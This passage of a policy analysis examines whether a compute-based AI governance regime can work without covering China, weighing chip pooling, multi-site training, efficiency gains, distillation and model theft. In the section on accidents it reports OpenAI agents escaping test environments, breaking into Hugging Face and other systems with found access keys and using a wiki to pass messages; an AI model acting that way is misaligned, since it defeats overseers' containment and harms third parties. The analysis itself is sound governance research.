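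Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, makes the disadvantage larger. Most of the chip time goes into generating the attempts, and generating text leaves much of a processor idle. Denain and Wu assume chips run at 15% to 35% of peak in the main stage of training, but at 20% or less in reinforcement learning. A hundred days of reinforcement learning therefore adds fewer FLOP than a hundred days of ordinary training on the same chips, so a threshold that counts only FLOP will understate how much of a developer's capacity this stage uses.

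A developer behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can copy what works. Epoch AI notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. MiniMax's high share for final runs would fit this explanation, but that share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show how much copying reduces the need for experiments. Even a developer that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version.

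The breakdowns are good evidence that a developer with little compute will usually be late, but weaker evidence that it can't build a dangerous model at all. A developer that doesn't need revenue can do research with the chips that would otherwise serve customers. It would still need chips to run thousands of copies of its models, for example to do AI research. But one or a few copies might be enough for some dangerous uses, and anyone who later obtained the model's parameters could run more.

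### If China pooled its chips

China could train a much larger model if the state pooled the country's compute in one project. If it pooled two-thirds of the 1.8 million H100e inside China, as in AI Futures Project's scenario, the project would have 1.2 million H100e, as much as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. In a hundred days, those chips could do 4 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% of peak or 2 × 10^27 at 20%. Both totals exceed the estimated training compute for Mythos 5.

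The project would also have compute left for experiments. If it used its chips only for research and spent the same share on final runs as OpenAI, it could do 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP of final training a year at 40% of peak. By pooling its chips, China could therefore train a 2026-scale frontier model without increasing chip production. Keeping up afterward would be harder, because OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

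Those 1.2 million H100e would not all be good for training, because they would include H20s and several generations of Huawei chips. RAND estimated that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match a cluster of 100,000 B200s. That is a third of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. A cluster with three times as many chips also uses more energy and is harder to coordinate. Chips of different makes run different software and work at different speeds, so engineers can't simply combine them in one run.

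China's chips are scattered among many owners. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centers belonging to over 60 operators. The largest cloud company leases about a fifth of national capacity. These figures cover ordinary computing as well as AI, but they suggest how many companies the state would have to deal with to gather chips for a large training run. Some of these companies need their chips to serve existing customers. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, for example, has 345 million monthly users, who would notice if the government took its chips.

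Competition spreads the chips further. In October, The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described three large companies from other parts of the technology industry that had begun building language models, and compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Each entrant needs chips for its own experiments, many of which repeat work competitors have done.

China already has a state program for linking data centers, "Eastern Data, Western Compute", but it has not produced anything like a single AI project. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), China had 633 large data centers and 60 centers for AI a year after the program began. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10^20 operations a second. CSIS calculates that five American companies had thirty times as much at the end of 2024, but it rates each of their H100s at four times the training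 speed used in the Horinger calculation. At that lower speed, the ratio falls to about seven. The two figures still aren't directly comparable, because Hanso gives the Chinese target in 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the 16-bit arithmetic usual in AI training.

American compute is spread out too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the total, but DeepMind probably used less than half of Google's share. The distribution can also change quickly without a government order. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100e. A Chinese developer with enough money could do the same at Horinger.

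This makes pooling hard to detect. If Huawei gave one developer all three buildings, the campus would look the same in satellite images. Harithas expects China to hide new clusters as well, perhaps among aluminum smelters whose power use would disguise them, and thinks the United States might not learn of major Chinese advances until one or two years later. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's total data center capacity already differed by a factor of 15.

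### Training across several sites

A developer with enough chips in total may not need them all in one place. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

The difficulty is the amount of data that must move between sites. In the usual method, every site holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the sites combine the corrections they have calculated to keep the copies identical. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the corrections come to 2 terabytes, which take 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If the calculation takes 20 seconds, the chips spend eight-ninths of their time waiting.

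A developer can reduce the time chips spend waiting by using faster connections or having the sites exchange data less often. If each site takes 100 steps before combining results, the same connection adds 160 seconds to every 2,000 seconds of work, so the chips wait only 7% of the time. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computation. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because most of the chips generate attempts independently. They need new parameters only occasionally, and they send back text instead of corrections to the parameters.

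China has built a research network that could help it train a model across data centers in different cities. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by the data center company Introl, says the network opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities. The post repeats a claim that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure means little without the size of the model and the number of chips involved, because training a small model across two cities is far easier than training a trillion-parameter model across forty.

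Training across several sites means a developer doesn't need one enormous building, but it takes just as many chips, and somewhat more if the method is less efficient. Splitting a run this way mainly helps a developer whose chips are already scattered or who wants to hide the run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. They warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Sixteen sites with 5,000 H100s each would have about as much compute as Horinger.

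### Which kind of coverage each regime needs

The best measure of coverage for reporting and testing duties is the share of capable developers that the rules bind. Chip share is a poor measure because a developer with 0.4% of the world's compute can pass the European threshold in days. The number of capable developers is also growing. The first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A developer outside the rules leaves a gap in what governments know, but the reports from everyone else are still useful.

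A limit on pace depends on how much research compute the largest uncovered developer has. Under the strict option that AI Futures Project considered, a company could use 5% of its compute to make models more capable. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been 87,000 H100e, slightly more than Horinger has. A Chinese developer with a site the size of Horinger would have roughly as much research compute as OpenAI under the limit, while a national pool of 1.2 million H100e would have about 14 times as much. China's share of the world's chips is the same in both cases. Such a regime therefore has to monitor whether China is concentrating its chips, and its limit needs a margin in case China pools them before outsiders notice.

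A halt needs to cover nearly all frontier-relevant chips, wherever they are. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, which about 290 H100s can reach in a hundred days, covering 99% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would leave out 200,000, enough for almost 700 forbidden runs at once. China's share of annual production isn't enough to determine whether any of these regimes must cover China, because it leaves out the chips already in use.

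Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could rely less on watching every calculation during a halt if they divided chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, because sending text requires little bandwidth, but they couldn't exchange training updates fast enough for an efficient large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, which in China would require Beijing's consent.

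Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that international cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very secure model parameters preserve the American lead. The US government could then control frontier development through domestic rules. This exception applies only to frontier development. Chinese developers could be years behind and still have far more compute than a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows.

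## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds every year, according to the middle of the published estimates. Today, Huawei's Horinger data center would need fifteen months for a training run on the scale estimated for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If compute requirements keep falling at that rate, then about seventeen months from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in a hundred days. Premise 4, that dangerous capabilities stay out of reach of developers with little compute, is therefore safe to rely on only if the regime has to work for just a year or two.

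### Measuring the gains

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. To measure it, researchers fix a level of performance, such as an exam score, and find how much training compute developers needed to reach it at different dates. If reaching a score took 9 × 10^24 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^24 the next, efficiency tripled. The gains come from better model designs, better training data and better ways of dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text.

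A much-cited 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The two rates are close after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models and found that a given score on another exam, MMLU-Pro, took 7.5 times less compute in late 2024 than in early 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates faster rates from Meta's Llama models, with wide margins of error.

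Small-scale experiments give a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models by pairing each year's public data with every year's public model design. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
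| Study of 231 models | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Price of running open-weight models | Recent years | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2024 | 3.5 times | |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Llama models | 4 to 8 times | 1 to 10 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | |

The yearly figures in the first, third and last rows are conversions, and the last assumes that the gains from data and design multiply.

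People close to the companies mention faster declines. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the compute needed falls about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The highest figures probably include gains from other sources, because developers may have tuned later models to the tests or trained them to reason at length before answering. Threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate, but the true rate could easily be twofold or fivefold.

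### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly rate assumes that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from small models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The study of 231 models had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested.

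Most of the difference seems to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The most important is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the scale of typical notable models in 2023 gives a gap of several hundred times, but that is a long extrapolation because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

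If this pattern still holds, dangerous capabilities will spread to server rooms with a few hundred chips more slowly than the average rates suggest. The pattern is less reassuring about China's larger developers, which already train at around 10^25 FLOP, far above the scale where these methods start to help.

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how scale can inflate a company's own estimate of its efficiency gains. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the company concludes that efficiency rose by a factor of 3.3. But at the 2025 scale, the new methods might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5. A developer that can't add chips gets this smaller gain at best. At that yearly rate, it would take 30 months to make up a tenfold compute disadvantage,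 rather than the 23 months implied by the company's estimate.

### How long a developer with less compute takes

Suppose one developer reaches a capability today, and a second has 1/k as much compute. The second developer's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, grows by a factor of g every year. After t years it has g^t times as much as it started with, and it reaches the capability when g^t equals k. So the delay in years is

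t = ln k / ln g.

If a developer has a tenth of the compute and efficiency triples every year, the delay is 2.1 years. If its chips also quadruple every year, g is 12 and the delay falls to about 11 months.

For the field as a whole, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10. Chinese developers probably add compute more slowly. If the world's stock of compute doubled every year, a Chinese developer with a constant share of it would also double its compute. Multiplying that by the same 3 for better algorithms gives a g of 6. The table uses the two compute ratios discussed earlier, 3.5 for China's best-equipped developer and 10 for the top five developers in each country.

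| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in chips | g | Delay with k = 3.5 | Delay with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | None | 2 | 22 months | 40 months |
| 3 times | None | 3 | 14 months | 25 months |
| 3 times | 2 times | 6 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 3 times | 4 times | 12 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 2 times | 20 | 5 months | 9 months |

AI Futures Project estimated the American lead in August at four to eight months, which fits the smaller compute ratio. But some of the strongest Chinese models come from developers with far fewer chips than ByteDance, and the formula predicts a much longer delay for them than has been observed.

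The clearest case is Zhipu's newest open-weight model. According to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an American developer found in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months before that finding, Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release.

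In 2025 Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on compute as the average of Zhipu and MiniMax. If the compute ratio k was 20, Zhipu's effective compute would have had to grow about 1,300-fold a year to match Anthropic's model in five months. Zhipu may have devoted a larger share of its compute to this model than Anthropic did, but even if k was 5, the growth would have had to be 48-fold a year. The true delay was somewhat longer than five months, because Anthropic had its model before announcing it and Zhipu matched it in only one field. Even so, chips and ordinary efficiency gains are unlikely to explain the whole result.

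If American developers' chips quadruple each year and Chinese developers' chips only double, k doubles annually. With k starting at 3.5 and efficiency tripling each year on both sides, the formula gives a delay that rises from 8 months to 13 after one year and 18 after two. Premise 3 could therefore become more accurate if chip supplies diverge, although the delays measured in 2026 do not support a lead of a year or more.

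### Wider access and a moving frontier

Rising efficiency helps developers with little compute and those with a lot. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, in which each developer gets a better model for the same money. The developers who spend most therefore usually discover new capabilities first, and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

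Mertens and colleagues found evidence for both effects. Among the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, which supports the view that a developer without enough chips will fall behind the leaders. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed for a fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers' models were included. Those reductions include the benefits of training on stronger models' outputs, so they overstate the gains from better methods alone. The data also end in March 2025, before most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

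The access effect weakens a halt most, because a halt is supposed to keep a dangerous capability from existing anywhere, and every year more developers outside the rules can reach it. A reporting rule with a fixed FLOP threshold also weakens, because developers can eventually train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. The rule still covers new capabilities when they first appear, provided the leading developers are inside the bloc. Tests on those developers' models then give everyone some warning of what others will soon be able to build.

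That warning is less useful if defense is difficult. Pilz and colleagues suggest the leaders could use their better models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding attacks on computer networks. But they point out that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model helped design. They also expect well-resourced states to stay much closer to the frontier than individuals, so a Chinese developer would leave the leaders less time to prepare than a small criminal group would.

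The performance effect makes a compute cap less effective at limiting the pace of AI progress. If efficiency triples every year, a developer with a fixed number of chips still increases its effective compute 81-fold in four years. Developers outside the regime get the same benefit from their own chips. A cap meant to hold progress to a certain speed would have to tighten whenever efficiency improved faster than expected.

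Performance ceilings could also reduce the advantage of having more compute. On a task with a natural limit, such as recognizing a fixed set of spoken commands, extra compute eventually stops helping and slower developers catch up. A dangerous task may require only a certain level of capability, in which case a Chinese model that reaches that level is no less dangerous because a better American model exists.

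### Catching up without more compute

In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, developers share efficiency gains equally and can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, a developer can also learn from others' work or obtain a model that someone else has trained. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to improve its efficiency: inventing better methods than its rivals, copying their innovations, and using their models to help train its own.

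Published methods are the easiest to copy. Patel and Han used only public designs and public data, and the combined gain was still about 44-fold over six years. Any Chinese developer with competent engineers could have achieved the same gains. A bloc regime could discourage publication of the most useful methods, but that would also hinder outside researchers and wouldn't remove what is already public.

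Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can save a lot of compute, especially on difficult tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds of failed attempts before finding a good solution, whereas a developer that distills can train directly on the solution.

The two House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities taken from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. It also says American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. Evidence that a company collected outputs does not show how much of its model's ability came from them. But distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, would help explain why Zhipu's delay was so much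 shorter than its compute implied.

Distillation mostly transfers what the stronger model can already do, so it is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead. It also requires access to that model, which American companies can restrict by closing suspicious accounts, limiting how much one customer can extract, or keeping their best models to themselves. Each of these steps would help a bloc regime and wouldn't need Beijing's agreement, although paying customers would also lose some access.

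Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without the compute needed to train it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Safeguards offer little protection after release. The House committees say that anyone can strip them from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of compute. They also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the fall of 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

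Much smaller models can also be dangerous. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and finds that campaigns causing serious social harm need only modest compute. These models increasingly run on cheap hardware. A regime built around the largest training runs does little about them, whether or not it covers China.

Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That would slow their spread to other countries and criminals, but it would also make China's progress harder to measure, because outsiders would be comparing the best American models with Chinese models that were no longer the country's best.

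A thief who copies a model's parameters gets its capabilities immediately. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in a little over two hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Stolen research could matter for longer than a stolen model, because better methods improve every later training run.

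Theft also makes accidents at home harder to contain. Barnett notes that once a dangerous model exists, its owner could delete every known copy and still be unable to prove to other governments that none remained. Good security is therefore as important to a bloc regime as the threshold, because theft can take a capability outside the regime even if American developers reached it under careful supervision.

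### Gains that stay secret

American developers could widen their lead if they found better methods and kept them secret. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing these figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

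*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss across 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

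Secret improvements in method could produce such a change, but so could a delayed increase in compute. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this reading, the company was catching up with what its chips already allowed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits that explanation. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of code.

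Loss also misses much of what makes recent models capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained with much more reinforcement learning. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149. According to an AI-written summary in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR note of December 5 offers a possible reason why general measures don't show the same acceleration as loss. The suggested reason is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, so better prediction does not improve every model equally.

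If secret methods did give American developers a lasting advantage, the delay before Chinese developers caught up would be much longer. If an American developer had 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival and used it five times as efficiently, the effective value of k would be 17.5, and with g at 6 the delay would be 19 months instead of 8. Theft, copying and distillation would become more valuable to the Chinese developer, so the lead would depend heavily on security.

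Zhipu's result in September suggests that no such gap had opened in hacking by the spring of 2026, but it is weaker evidence about the models that followed. Nobody can measure the delay for a capability until the second developer reaches it, so a lead that began to grow in 2026 might not appear in these measurements until well into 2027.

### A threshold that falls each year

As a given capability takes less compute to reach, a regime could lower its training threshold. Barnett accepts that a regime meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability would have to do this. The difficulty is that the regime would quickly need to monitor small groups of chips. The table starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and gives the number of H100s that could reach it in a hundred days at 40% of their peak rate.

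| Years | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 14,500 | 9,600 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 3,200 | 290 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 1,100 | 29 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 360 | 3 |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic in the bottom rows, since Gundlach and colleagues found much slower gains at small scale. Even in the middle column, inspectors would go from watching very large data centers to watching ordinary server rooms within four years. Newer chips are several times as powerful as H100s, so the number of physical chips would be even smaller.

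A falling threshold keeps the rules up to date for developers already subject to them. It gives a bloc regime no more power over Chinese developers, except those who rent chips inside the bloc. As the threshold falls, more of the compute already in China could support a forbidden training run.

Barnett argues that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Inspectors might track leading researchers and interview them regularly. A bloc could impose these restrictions on its own researchers, and Chinese developers would then have fewer published methods to copy. But Chinese researchers could continue their work, and the restrictions would become much less effective in any country once AI systems could do the research themselves.

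A single compute threshold for reporting can't work for long both to cover only the most capable models and to catch a fixed dangerous capability. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so the first purpose needs a rising threshold, while the second needs a falling one as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the ratio between the two thresholds grows about 15-fold annually.

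Pachocki has proposed using loss to set common limits. Such limits would automatically account for improvements in pretraining, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how much compute was used to train it. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that a complete regime would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss as a measure. Lorica summarizes two of Anthropic's concerns: a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and companies could use the wait to find better training methods.

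Tests of a model's abilities would capture gains from both stages of training, so they would be a better basis than FLOP for deciding when an American developer must stop and add safeguards. However, if a Chinese developer keeps its best model private, outsiders cannot get its loss or test results without its cooperation. They can estimate its chip supply from satellite images and sales records, but every gain in efficiency makes those estimates a poorer guide to what it can build.

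## When one developer outside the regime defeats it

Premise 5, that a developer who is behind does not defeat the regime, is true of only some harms. If rules in the bloc prevent an accident at an American company, a Chinese developer a few months behind cannot undo that. But if the rules keep a dangerous American model off the market, the same developer can undo most of the benefit by releasing an equally dangerous model a few months later.

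### Total effort and the weakest participant

Economists sort such cases by how contributions to a public good combine. A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Contributions usually add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and sometimes the largest does.

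In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett applies the same distinction to countries. His earlier chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives examples. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, so a country that keeps polluting reduces the benefit of other countries' cuts without canceling it. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest participant, because any country that still has the disease can spread it again. Inventing the polio vaccine once was enough for every country to use it.

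Developers contribute to a safety compute regime by being cautious, which can mean testing, secure containment, or slowing or stopping research. Whether the regime needs every developer depends on which harm this caution is meant to prevent.

### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents at covered developers add up, like emissions. Parrack reports that in the summer of 2026, after escaping their test environments, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a German software wiki as a message board, pulled US census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a nonpublic Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations. Rules that bound only the bloc could have required better containment at OpenAI, and Chinese developers could not have canceled the benefit.

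Preventing accidents need not shorten the American lead, either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra compute for safety comes from customers, capability research stays on schedule. In the main version of the model, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Also slowing capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured, but the company's schedule does not depend on those assumptions.

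Gan's model has only one developer. Suppose an uncovered developer later goes through the same stage of development without the extra safety work, and a catastrophe at either company would harm everyone. If the two risks are independent and each starts at 25%, the covered company's precautions lower the total risk from 44% to 36%, a gain of 8 points instead of the 11 with only one developer. If each starts at 75%, the total falls from 94% to 88%, a gain of 6 points instead of 24. An uncovered developer therefore cancels a larger share of the benefit when the technology is more dangerous.

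A developer who is behind may also take larger risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of people playing a simplified race, participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often. A game between individuals is weak evidence about companies or governments, but it gives no reason to expect a follower to be as careful as the leader.

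Whether a frontier model escapes control therefore depends, in the end, on the developer that does least to prevent it. Until developers behind the leaders reach the dangerous level of capability, only the leaders can cause the disaster. If a follower is months behind, restraint by the leaders only delays the risk until the follower reaches that level.

### Misuse and pressure to race

One developer outside the regime can defeat it much sooner when the risk is misuse of widely available models. If that developer publishes a model that can build cyberattack tools, criminals no longer need access to a restricted American one. Zhipu's open-weight model reached roughly that level about five months after Anthropic's. Restricting a model therefore gives protection mainly until an uncovered developer publishes a comparable one.

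Defenders can use that time to prepare. Barrett notes that because a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others, countries are likely to spend less on preventing a bioterrorist attack and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A bloc regime could likewise limit damage by letting defenders use the best restricted models to find and fix software flaws before a similar model becomes public.

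The pressure to race comes from every rival close enough to win, and much of it comes from competition among American companies inside the bloc. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. Rules that bind every developer in the bloc remove the pressure they put on each other, but the pressure from Chinese developers remains and grows as the bloc's lead shrinks.

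A regime could also strengthen rival developers it doesn't cover. Barrett describes how countries that cut pollution raise their industry's costs, so polluting production moves elsewhere. Rules that kept good American models off the market would likewise send customers and their money to Chinese developers. A cap on research has less of this effect, because companies can keep selling their existing models.

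### How long a lead lasts

An eight-month lead means that the follower can do today what the leader could do eight months ago. Suppose the two would advance equally fast if neither held back, and the bloc then slows to a fraction s of its full speed. The follower gains 1 − s months on the bloc every month, so a lead of L months ends after

L / (1 − s) months.

With a lead of eight months and the bloc at half speed, the lead lasts 16 months.

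If the follower copies part of its progress from the leader, that part slows down when the leader does. Call the copied share c. The follower then moves at a speed of (1 − c) + cs, which exceeds the bloc's speed by (1 − c)(1 − s), and the lead lasts

L / [(1 − c)(1 − s)] months.

If half the follower's progress comes from copying, the same eight-month lead lasts 32 months. The table shows how many months the lead lasts at each end of AI Futures Project's estimate of the lead.

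| Bloc's speed | 4-month lead, no copying | 8-month lead, no copying | 4-month lead, half copied | 8-month lead, half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (halt) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 25% | 5 | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| 50% | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 75% | 16 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 90% | 40 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The larger numbers overstate the delay. In 16 months at half speed, the bloc makes eight months of progress, so it is delayed by only eight months. The total delay available before the follower catches up is L / (1 − c), whatever speed the bloc chooses. A milder limit spreads the same delay over a longer time. Without copying, the delay equals the lead, which is Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead.

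Published estimates fit the formula. AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The formula gives a year for a six-month lead if half of Chinese progress is copied. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, estimates about six months, which the formula gives for the same lead with no copying. The share of Chinese progress that comes from copying therefore matters as much as the size of the lead, and nobody has measured that share well.

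The formula also shows a conflict between two aims of a bloc regime. A limit on pace gives safety researchers more time before the first dangerous model, but leaves defenders less time between the first and the second. Suppose American developers are six months from a dangerous hacking ability and a Chinese developer is 14 months from it. At full speed, defenders get eight months with the American model before the Chinese one appears. If the bloc moves at half speed and the Chinese developer copies nothing, the American model takes 12 months and the Chinese one still takes 14, so defenders get two months. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying the bloc, that half slows too, and defenders get almost seven months.

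Several things that the formula leaves out could change the result:

- The follower may not move at the leader's full speed. If China pooled its chips and moved 20% faster than that, the 16 months would shrink to 11. If more compute makes American research faster, as Parrack argues, the lead would last longer.
- Copying becomes less useful as the follower gets closer, so c would fall over time.
- A developer can draw level in one field, such as hacking, while remaining behind in others.
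- Theft could end the lead at once.
- The bloc may notice Chinese progress late. If its information is three months old, it can safely use only five months of an eight-month lead, or ten months at half speed.

### A 15% cap on capabilities research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a detailed plan to limit the pace of AI development that AI Futures Project published in November, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies first disclose how they use their compute and then shift most of it away from making models more capable. In their example of an unrestricted company, 66% of compute contributes to capabilities and 19% serves customers without feeding back into training. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

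Each company would log every job that ran on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they helped make models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, accept that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic method. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%.

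Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the pace of AI development needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute, because a company could break almost any rule by using compute that nobody effectively monitors. A bloc regime would not effectively monitor any of the compute inside China.

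A company that cut research from 66% to 15% of its compute would keep 23% of its research compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the company would continue at about 48% of full speed, and an eight-month lead would last about 15 months if Chinese developers copied nothing. But without copying, an eight-month lead allows only eight months of delay, and the plan would use up roughly the whole lead. For American developers to delay by a full year and stay ahead, at least a third of Chinese progress would have to come from copying them.

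Larsen and Dean call a year's delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Both plans they suggest for this are international.

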